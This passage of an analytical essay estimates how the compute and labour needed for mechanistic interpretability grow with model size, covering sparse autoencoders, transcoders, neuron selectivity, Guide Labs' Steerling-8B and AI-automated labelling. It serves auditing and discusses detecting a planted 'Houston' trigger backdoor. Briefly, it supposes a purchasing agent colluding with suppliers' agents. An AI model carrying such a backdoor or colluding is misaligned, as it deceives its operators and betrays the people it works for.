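One run of the model produces activations for every layer, so collecting them takes little compute. Breaking every layer into features takes a lot, and brings the total close to the "alignment tax of 100%" that the Alignment Research Center considers bearable. The figures leave out failed runs, communication between chips and labelling the features.

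Actual efforts have used much less compute because the dictionaries were smaller. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Most had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or at least 6 × 10²² operations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk because storing them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again.

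Gemma Scope's successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for it, about five times as much as for the original, and training over 1 trillion parameters in total. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists the same dictionary sizes for all five models: 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, and up to a million at four selected layers. Because the dictionary sizes stay the same while the largest model is 100 times the size of the smallest, the resources Google DeepMind chose to use don't show how much it would take to reach equal quality across the models.

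Tracing circuits requires a related tool, the transcoder, which predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input. The replacement model behind the Dallas diagram uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder has to connect 171 pairs of layers in an 18-layer model and 3,240 in an 80-layer model. McDougall and colleagues found that with software that exploits sparsity, compute grows roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma models.

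Almost any research group can now train ordinary transcoders on a small model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. That is at most 5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of what the first Gemma Scope took. Trying out settings on a single layer of the same model took another 300 hours, so a budget based only on the final run would have covered about a third of the total.

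### Larger models need larger dictionaries

In the OpenAI paper, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, with k fixed at 32. Their most important finding for α is that larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error and had a worse exponent, meaning that each additional latent helped less. They report this in two sentences and plot the curves, but don't state how fast the required number of latents grows with model size. They do give an exponent of about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, compared with −0.163 for GPT-4. At these rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 70 times as many for GPT-4, though the two models differ in more than size.

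A forecast can go badly wrong if the exponent worsens even slightly. If the next model's exponent were −0.15 and nothing else in the formula changed, matching the error that 16 million latents achieve on GPT-4 would take about four times as many latents. With an exponent of −0.14, it would take about 15 times as many. If the exponent keeps moving toward zero as models grow, α rises with model size, and no single value is right.

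Results from Koriagin and colleagues allow a very rough estimate of how dictionary size must grow with model size. They trained dictionaries of 32,000 latents on three Qwen3 models, and the share of variance explained fell from 79.6% at 1.7 billion parameters to 74.3% at 8 billion. On Llama, doubling the dictionary from 32,000 latents added 2.2 percentage points, and doubling it again added 1.7. If Qwen3-8B gained at the same declining rate, it would need slightly more than three doublings, or about nine times as many latents, to match the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is 4.7 times smaller. The required dictionary size would then grow as N^1.4, where N is the number of model parameters. The estimate relies on single training runs at one layer per model and on a curve from another model family, so the true exponent could easily be half as large.

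### A range for α

Let the required dictionary size grow as N^s. If developers deepen and widen their models in proportion, the number of layers times the width grows as N^(2/3). The number of distinct tokens grows in line with the dictionary, as Koriagin and colleagues found, and the total number of training tokens grows as its 0.65th power, as Gao and colleagues found. The work then grows as

- N^(1+s) for running the model
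- N^(2/3+1.65s) for training dictionaries at every layer.

| Growth of the dictionary, s | Exponent for running the model | Exponent for training the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same size for every model) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 (the Qwen estimate) | 2.4 | 3.0 |

A reasonable range for α is therefore 1 to 3, with 2 as the central value. The lower end applies if analysts can meet the assurance level without larger dictionaries, for example with probes, which use most of their compute to run the model. It would also apply if Cammarata is right that researchers can read neurons directly. The upper end applies if every layer needs a dictionary of constant quality and the Qwen estimate is about right.

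The central value is a judgement. It is lower than the Qwen estimate implies because analysts may not need equal quality at every layer, and because better methods can lower the exponent, as the Alignment Research Center's work on random networks showed. Developers might also train models to be easier to interpret. But the exponent could be higher for two reasons. All these exponents hold an average error fixed, whereas an assurance level concerns flaws that may be too rare to affect the average. And α would rise over time if larger models keep making each latent less useful. For mixture-of-experts models, the range may be too high, since adding experts raises N without adding layers or width.

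If α is 2, the work grows as fast as training compute, so a constant share of that compute is enough. If α is 1, the share needed shrinks. If α is 3 and model size grows 2.2-fold a year, a share that starts at 1% passes 10% in the third year.

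## Whether larger models are harder to interpret

A larger model can take more work to explain for two reasons. It may contain more parts, and each part may be harder to understand. If the number of parts grows as N^p and the work on each part as N^q, where N is the number of parameters, then

α = p + q

Suppose a model ten times larger has five times as many features, and each feature takes twice as much work to interpret. The total work grows tenfold, so α is 1. Dictionary scaling laws are mainly about p, the exponent for the number of features. For q, the exponent for work per feature, there is some evidence for a positive value, for a negative one and for zero.

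### A test with human participants

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) compares how interpretable nine image-processing networks are to people. In its psychophysical test, participants saw some images that activate one unit of a network strongly and others that activate it weakly. They then picked which of two new images would activate the unit more. People who understand what a unit responds to usually pick correctly, so the share of correct answers measures how interpretable the unit is.

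More than 130,000 responses on 767 units showed no effect of model size or amount of training data on how easily people could interpret the units. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs looked slightly worse than older ones. This suggests q is about zero for this kind of understanding. But the test covers one unit at a time, and someone who can predict which picture activates a unit may still not know what the network uses it for.

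### Neurons that recur across models

An average over all units can hide two groups that move in opposite directions as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found such a split in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* by looking for neurons shared by independently trained models.

To find matching neurons, the researchers ran two models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text and recorded every neuron's activations. They then calculated how strongly each neuron's activations in one model correlated with those of each neuron in the other. If two neurons each correlated most strongly with the other, the researchers called them Rosetta Neurons. Their language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and their vision models from 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

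In both kinds of model, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. From the smallest language model to the largest, the total grew 50-fold, so the matched group grew 7- to 15-fold and its share shrank by a factor of 3 to 7. The cleanest comparison uses pairs of Pythia models trained the same way from different random starting points. At 14 million parameters, 517 of 3,072 neurons matched (17%), and at 410 million parameters, 5,178 of 98,304 did (5%). Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

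Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a neuron has a single meaning, so Dravid and colleagues used proxies. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary and calculated excess kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate a neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As a check, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

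Matched neurons became more selective on both measures as models grew. In the language models, the selectivity of unmatched neurons stayed near zero, and in the vision models, GPT-5.4 judged fewer of them to have a single meaning as size increased. When used to pick out JavaScript from code in six languages, one matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B scored 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 expected from random selection.

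Their explanation is that features compete for neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let the r-th have importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly that feature stands out from others in the neuron that represents it best. A network with n neurons has a total budget for s_r proportional to n, and each further gain in cleanness is worth less than the last. The best allocation is then

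s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

where the cutoff r₀ grows as n^(1/β). If β is 1.5 and the network gets ten times as many neurons, the cutoff moves out by a factor of 4.6, and the most important features become about ten times cleaner. Everything past the cutoff remains smeared across many neurons, and there is more and more of it. With β at 1.5, the predicted exponent is 0.67, within the measured range.

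The pattern may depend on how developers train their models. DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training puts extra constraints on the intermediate layers, showed no clear trend. The finding that a large majority of neurons are unmatched also appears to conflict with Cammarata's view that researchers can read neurons directly. Both could be right, since he counts each direction of a neuron separately and an unmatched neuron can still have one function, but nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same model.

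The neurons that get clearer as models grow include only some of the ones an auditor needs to understand. A neuron counts as matched if other models have it too. If someone secretly trains the Houston trigger into one model, no independently trained model will contain it, so the neurons involved would probably be unmatched, and unmatched neurons don't get clearer. Flaws that many models pick up from the same web text are more likely to appear among the matched neurons.

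### Building the explanation into the model

All of this concerns models not trained to be interpretable. In February 2026, Guide Labs, which sells an alternative, released a language model trained to be interpretable. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented it as the first model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) reported that it was still the largest public model of its kind in August.

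*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes how the company built it. The company first assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and had a small AI model label 1.2 trillion tokens of training text, passage by passage. In a blind comparison, people rated how well concept names fit, giving a sample of the library's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

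In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a list of numbers, h, and the output layer converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two, which rewrites h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

- k is the contribution of the known concepts. Each has a learned direction, multiplied by how strongly the concept is present.
- u is the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learns during training without labels.
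- ε is the residual, meaning whatever k and u leave over.

Because the output layer is linear, the score of any token y splits into three parts:

score(y) = W_y·k + W_y·u + W_y·ε

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that token. Extra training objectives reward the model for detecting the labelled concepts, for capturing what they miss in the discovered ones, and for keeping the two sets from carrying the same information.

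The split is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. Its usefulness depends on how small the residual is and whether the concepts' labels are accurate. The split also covers only the last step of the computation. On the Dallas prompt, it might show that a concept for Texas raised the score of "Austin", but not how the earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas.

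### A fixed offset or a growing penalty

Many researchers expected that forcing a model to use human concepts would make it less capable, and that the loss would grow with scale. Madsen and colleagues tested this on language models that predict the next token and on ones that, like Steerling-8B, fill in masked tokens in blocks. They trained each kind with and without the concept module. They used four levels of compute per family, spanning three orders of magnitude, and four to six model sizes at each level.

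Madsen and colleagues report that the module causes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. For next-token models, prediction error scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For the other kind, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the smallest models, which the module handicaps because it makes up about 89% of all parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone. They don't read the slopes literally, which would mean that models with the module catch up as compute grows. The sweeps are therefore decent evidence against a fast-growing penalty, but they can't determine its size in frontier models. Steerling-8B ended with an error of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 forecast from the small models.

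The module makes up 4% of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, and would make up under 1% in frontier models if the library stayed the same size. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8. The claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers is based on this comparison. It beats the two weakest, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trails the best by 16 points. After training to follow instructions, it falls further behind, averaging 33.6 against 45.4 for five peers. Nobody has trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module, so it is unclear how much of either gap is due to the module rather than to less training compute.

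The decision to keep the residual is clearer evidence that making a model more interpretable can weaken it. Removing the residual would have forced every prediction through concepts, but in smaller trials this hurt the model's abilities enough that Madsen and colleagues left it in.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the more surprising claim that interpretability improves with scale. It reports that four measures all got better as compute increased. Among the small models, fitting each measure to parameters and training tokens as separate variables explained 62% to 94% of the variation, compared with 49% to 75% for total compute. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping known and discovered ones apart, while more training text made the concepts match their labels better.

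| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of known and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of token scores due to concepts (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
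| Match between concepts and labels, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs's description of the overlap as better than predicted is true only of the forecast from compute. The actual overlap was two and a half times the better-fitting forecast of 0.62. Instruction training then nearly doubled the overlap, which matters because almost all the models people use have had such training. The third measure also gives a more favourable picture than it appears to, because it counts known and discovered concepts together and so doesn't show what share of a score comes from concepts that a person has labelled.

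The company designed all four measures, and each tests something the concept module was built to provide. None measures whether an analyst would find a flaw. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ that the largest models passed in early 2025, so any conclusion about frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

### What outsiders found

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, concept leakage, in which a model learns to pass other information through a labelled concept. To counter this, they replaced the model's own concept predictions with the correct labels during part of training, but phased this out before the end.

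Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, ran an independent test that bears on the objection. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, and it recognised 51 of the 144 that described a medical hazard. In the cases written by physicians, they then overrode the concepts most associated with each hazard. The best setting, which oddly was the one that switched those concepts off, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Overriding random concepts gave statistically indistinguishable results, correcting 26 missed hazards and undoing 29 correct detections.

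Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's computation, noting that 99.92% of concept activations were close to zero. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it still leaves about 27 of the 33,732 known concepts active at a time, and the design uses at most 32. The failure to beat random concepts is more worrying, although it comes from one task, and the keyword rules that scored the answers may have missed some correct ones. Guide Labs also steers differently, by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers. It tested this method on 72 concepts before training the model to respond to steering. The method brought out the intended concept slightly more strongly than a written instruction did, but the text was much less fluent.

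Changing a model's behaviour is harder than detecting something in it. In the same study, steering an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with a sparse autoencoder corrected no errors, but a simple probe on that model's activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. An auditor looking for flaws mainly needs detection, so the steering results weaken Guide Labs' claim of control more than they weaken the case for using its concepts as a search tool.

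### Computations that have no shortcut

The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* also argues that no method can succeed beyond a certain complexity. It borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. An irreducible system has no such simplified model, so the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. The essay argues that ecosystems are irreducible and that a very capable AI interacting with its environment probably will be too. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the AI does would be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits would offer no reliable shortcut.

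The essay concedes that coarse predictions can still succeed. Biologists can't foresee most traits of an animal, but they can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about equal numbers of males and females. A commenter adds that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The author accepts that some coarse information may be recoverable but remains fairly pessimistic.

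Finding a particular flaw usually requires only a coarse understanding of the model. An analyst might have to run a model on every possible prompt to predict all its answers, but finding the Houston flaw only requires discovering that something in the network detects dates and raises the score of "Houston" when Dallas is also mentioned. That can be a short fact about a very complicated network. Running the model is also a poor way to find rare triggers. Such a fact may still be hard to find, and deliberately scrambling the model could hide it completely, but irreducibility gives no reason to expect the search to get harder as models grow.

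The argument is stronger for flaws that analysts can define only by their consequences. Suppose analysts worry that an agent managing a company's purchasing will, after six months, drift into colluding with its suppliers' agents. No component has to represent collusion at the start, since the behaviour may emerge from thousands of exchanges with other systems. An analyst may then have no better option than to run a long simulation, and the work would depend more on the length and variety of the agent's interactions than on N.

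The ecologists quoted in the essay conjecture that predictability falls as complexity increases, but only up to a threshold, possibly a low one, and then stays level. So even in ecology, irreducibility doesn't imply that predictability keeps falling. If the same held for AI, today's models might already be past the threshold, in which case larger ones would be no less predictable.

### What this implies for α

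Each of these results gives only part of α. Combining them requires the number of neurons, which grows as N^(2/3) if developers increase depth and width in proportion. The largest language model in the Rosetta study has about 300 times the parameters and 50 times the neurons of the smallest, which fits this relationship well.

| Result | Growth in the work | Effect of difficulty per part |
|---|---|---|
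| Zimmermann and colleagues, labelling every unit | N^0.7 for human labour | None (q is about 0) |
| Dravid and colleagues, matched neurons | N^0.3 to N^0.5, or less | Each gets clearer (q is below 0) |
| Dravid and colleagues, all other neurons | N^0.7, or more | No clearer, possibly less clear (q is 0 or above) |
| Madsen and colleagues, fixed concept library | N^1.3 for the module's compute | Improves on the company's own measures |
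| *The limited upside of interpretability* | No power of N | Matters for flaws defined by their consequences |

The low exponents in the first three rows exclude the compute for running the model. When that compute is included, α for compute is about 1 or above.

The fourth row assumes that 33,000 labelled concepts are enough for a model of any size. The module's compute per token is proportional to the number of concepts times the model's width, and the number of training tokens is proportional to N, so the module's total compute grows as N^(4/3) if the library stays fixed. If the library has to grow as N^(2/3), the module's compute grows as N^2, as training compute does, and its share of the total stops shrinking. If the library has to grow any faster, the fixed offset becomes a penalty that increases with model size. The Qwen estimate of how fast dictionaries must grow, N^1.4, is well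 above that limit, but a library of concepts that people find useful may not need to grow as fast as the full set of concepts a model represents.

These results don't justify changing the central estimate of 2 or the range of 1 to 3, but they do suggest using different parts of the range for different flaws. For flaws that involve common concepts shared by many models, q is probably zero or negative, and an estimate between 1 and 2 is reasonable. For rare or planted flaws, q could well be positive, and a cautious forecaster would use an estimate between 2 and 3 until planted-flaw tests on models of several sizes show otherwise.

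## How far AI can take over the analysis

Most of the exponents estimated so far describe only compute. The automation term in the margin formula, A, depends on how much of the labour AI can take over. AI now does nearly all the labelling of latents and part of the work of tracing circuits and testing hypotheses. Deciding whether an explanation is right is the hardest job to hand over.

### From activations to a sentence

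Researchers have used language models to label the parts of other models since 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended the approach to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released their software.

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline runs the subject model on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens that activated the latent, and gives the passages to a second model, the explainer (they used Llama 3.1 70B). For the "Texas" latent, the explainer might receive passages about Houston, cattle ranches and the state's governor, and return "references to Texas".

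Ordinary software can collect the examples, but the sample limits which latents anyone can explain. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the sample, and 30% were active at most 200 times. Collecting 40 examples of a latent that is active once in 100 million tokens would take around 4 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on ten times that much text, so a team that saved examples during training would have enough of them.

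Short passages can also leave out the text that triggers a latent. If a date in the first paragraph of a prompt makes the model answer "Houston" in the third, no 32-token passage contains both the date and the answer. Paulo and colleagues left such long-range latents for later work, because longer passages would require either fewer examples or a more expensive explainer.

Writing descriptions of latents was already routine for AI in 2024. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than Llama's, and both were similar to a person's. Later research has changed the evidence the explainer uses. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates explanations by putting a latent's internal representation into words, and SAGE, a system it cites, uses an agent to generate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a forerunner of SAEVerbalizer's approach, in which researchers insert a latent's activation into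 the subject model in place of a word and ask the model what the word means.

### How a broad explanation gets a high score

A good explanation predicts where the latent will be active in new text, and a model called the scorer tests whether it does. In the 2023 method, called simulation, the scorer reads the explanation and a passage, then guesses how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activations.

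Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer receives a mix of passages and picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and checks whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The test that needs the least compute uses a small model to measure how similar each passage is to the explanation.

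Suppose a latent is active only on mentions of Texas, which appear in one passage out of 10,000, and the explainer describes it as "places in the United States". A detection test might use 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 random ones. The scorer gets the first 100 right because they all mention a place in the United States. If 3% of random passages also mention one, the scorer gets 97 of the other 100 right, and the explanation scores 98.5%. Yet in ordinary text, only one in 300 passages that fit the description activates the latent.

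Such a label could lead an analyst to miss a flaw. If the explainer called the latent for the Houston trigger "dates", the label would score well and the analyst would have no reason to look at the latent again. Harder tests would include near misses, such as passages with a date but no mention of Dallas. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs refinement. But someone has to guess the narrower meaning to choose useful near misses.

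The choice of examples also affects the explanation itself. An explainer model given only the passages that activate a latent most strongly writes specific descriptions that miss the weaker activations. Including weaker examples makes the descriptions cover more, but they can become too broad to be informative. If researchers use only the strongest examples for both explaining and scoring, the score won't reflect the weaker activations that the description misses.

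Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations against 700 passages. Fuzzing scores matched the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation. But the raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a correct description of the activation, and none let them mark an explanation as too broad. Agreement with these ratings therefore doesn't show that a scoring method can detect overly broad explanations.

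Some latents are easier to explain by their effects than by their inputs. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but has no simple pattern in its inputs. To test such explanations, Paulo and colleagues strengthened a latent while the model was writing, then measured whether the resulting text made the explanation easier to guess. They expect this approach to scale better than explaining latents by their inputs. An explainer working from inputs has to approximate everything the subject model computes before the latent, which gets harder as models become more capable, while the latent's effect on the output may stay simple.

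### What sixteen million explanations cost

Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations costs $200 per million latents. That is probably too low, because reading the 40 passages alone would cost over $400 at the token prices implied by their scoring estimates. Testing costs far more than either figure, since the scorer reads 100 passages per latent for each test. The table applies their 2024 prices to a dictionary of 16 million latents, the size OpenAI trained for GPT-4. The last row assumes 30 seconds per label and $120 an hour, the rate for a software engineer in Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025).

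| Step | Cost per latent | Cost for 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanation, Llama | 0.02 cents | $3,200 |
| Similarity test, small model | 0.05 cents | $8,000 |
| Detection, Llama | 0.6 cents | $94,000 |
| Fuzzing, Llama | 0.7 cents | $108,000 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once, Llama | 3.6 cents | $576,000 |
| Simulation, token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2.19 | $35 million |
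| Writing the explanation, a person | $1.00 | $16 million |

Simulating a whole passage at once requires data that the providers of leading closed models don't offer, so a scorer built on one of those models would have to simulate the passage token by token. With such a scorer, testing the labels by the 2023 method would have cost more than paying people to write them.

Even the tests that need less computation require a lot of it when analysts cover every layer. The 80-layer model in the earlier example would have 1.28 billion latents. Running both detection and fuzzing on all of them with Llama would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, even if the software avoids rereading the repeated instructions. That is nearly twice as many as training the dictionaries takes, and more than training the subject model itself. Analysts could reduce the total by using fewer passages or by running the full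 tests only on latents that look suspicious.

Labelling scales better than dictionary training. If dictionary size grows as N^s, the number of latents across all layers grows as N^(s+1/3), and so does the compute needed to label them with a fixed explainer and scorer. When s is 1, that exponent is about 1.3, compared with about 2.3 for training the dictionaries. Labelling takes a lot of compute at today's sizes, but it is unlikely to be the step that makes interpretability fall behind.

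### From labels to circuits

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers took a few hours per prompt to trace a circuit, as in the Dallas example, and succeeded about a quarter of the time. If each attempt takes three hours, successful or not, explaining one prompt takes about 12 hours of skilled labour, or $1,440 at Ord's rate. Explaining a thousand prompts would take one person about six years.

Software now draws the graphs, but an analyst still has to group and interpret the features. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders avoid much of this work, though neither shows how one step leads to the next.

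The remaining work is a cycle of guessing and testing, which suits an agent that can write and run code. Paulo and colleagues cite agents from 2024 that ran repeated experiments to find the best description of a neuron in a vision model. An agent investigating the Houston flaw might notice that a date changes the answer, look for latents that are active only when the date is present, then suppress them one at a time and rerun the prompt. Each step would take a person a few minutes to a few hours. Some teams also have agents audit models in planted-flaw tests. Agents' success rates on AI research in general give a rough idea of how much of this work they can do.

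### What research agents get done

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing code for running models. An interpretability team needs both skills. Watching a dictionary train resembles checking a training run, while writing software that extracts activations from a new model efficiently is closer to writing code for running models.

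METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. By that measure, they should easily be able to do a circuit analysis that takes a skilled person three hours.

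The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

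Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is so much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, that AI's quick progress on short jobs such as labelling is weak evidence of how soon it will be able to analyse a circuit that takes a person an afternoon.

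Time horizons are also far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80% success rate. The trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark. He also discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed. Even so, an interpretability team's work looks more like the tasks inside those companies than like a benchmark.

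Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what would count as evidence against an explanation is very similar to designing an evaluation, so AI will probably take over this step later than the coding around it.

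### What an AI analyst costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of AI labour at a fixed level of ability is falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a model from April 2025 used 43 million output tokens to score about 27%, and one from December used 5 million. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost of that score fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be brittle elsewhere.

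Running detection and fuzzing tests with Llama on 16 million latents cost about $200,000 in 2024. If prices have fallen at Epoch AI's rate since then, tests of the same quality would now cost between $2,000 and $8,000. In the margin formula, a five- to tenfold fall in price each year equals 2.3 to 3.3 doublings a year, but 0.6 of those doublings come from cheaper hardware, which the formula already counts as g_H.

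Work at the limit of a model's ability is much more expensive. Ord used METR's data on cost and performance to calculate what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of about an hour and a half, the longest it could manage, and failed half of them. Ord cautions that METR's prices for OpenAI's models are only estimates, which may be several times too high.

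Epoch AI replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and that the same work soon gets cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a two-hour task that cost $240 with GPT-5 would cost $24 to $48 a year later. Both can be right, because a team that needs an agent's newest skills pays about as much as it would for a person, but would pay far less for those skills if it could wait a year.

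Interpretability teams may not be able to wait for prices to fall, because the models they study improve too. Labelling needs only a fixed level of ability, so it gets cheaper over time. But if judging a new model's reasoning requires an analyst about as capable as that model, the team has to pay the highest price every year. For a sense of the amounts, OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, two and a half times the cost of an eight-hour day at Ord's rate, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000.

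### When a tenth of the work stays human

Cheap AI labour can't speed up the part that people still do. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the equivalent point about parallel processors in 1967, and the formula now has his name. Let T be the time an analysis takes without AI and h the share of that time that stays human. If AI does the rest s times faster, the new time is

hT + (1 − h)T/s

Dividing T by this gives the speed-up:

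S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and S approaches 1/h. If h is 0.1, the speed-up therefore always stays below 10. AI that works 10 times faster than people makes the whole analysis 5.3 times faster, AI that works 100 times faster makes it 9.2 times faster, and AI that works 1,000 times faster makes it 9.9 times faster.

Most of the gain from speed therefore comes early. Going from ten times to a hundred times faster adds 0.8 bits to the margin, but going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 0.1. After that, A grows only if people hand over more of the work. For A to keep doubling every year, the human share has to halve every year.

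A measured speed-up in research limits how large the human share of the work can be. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, at most half of the work that set the pace there was still going at its old speed. Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

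OpenAI's success rates allow a rough estimate of how fast A is growing. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and the person redoes the task after a failure, the expected human time in hours is

1/3 + 3(1 − p)

At March's success rate of 23%, the work takes 2.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.14 times. At October's 46%, it takes just under 2 hours, a speed-up of 1.54 times. The gain over those seven months corresponds to about 0.75 doublings a year, far below the 3.3 that METR's time horizons would suggest. Even 0.75 may be too high for interpretability, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and presumably choose suitable ones. The speed-up also applies only to labour, not to the compute needed to train dictionaries.

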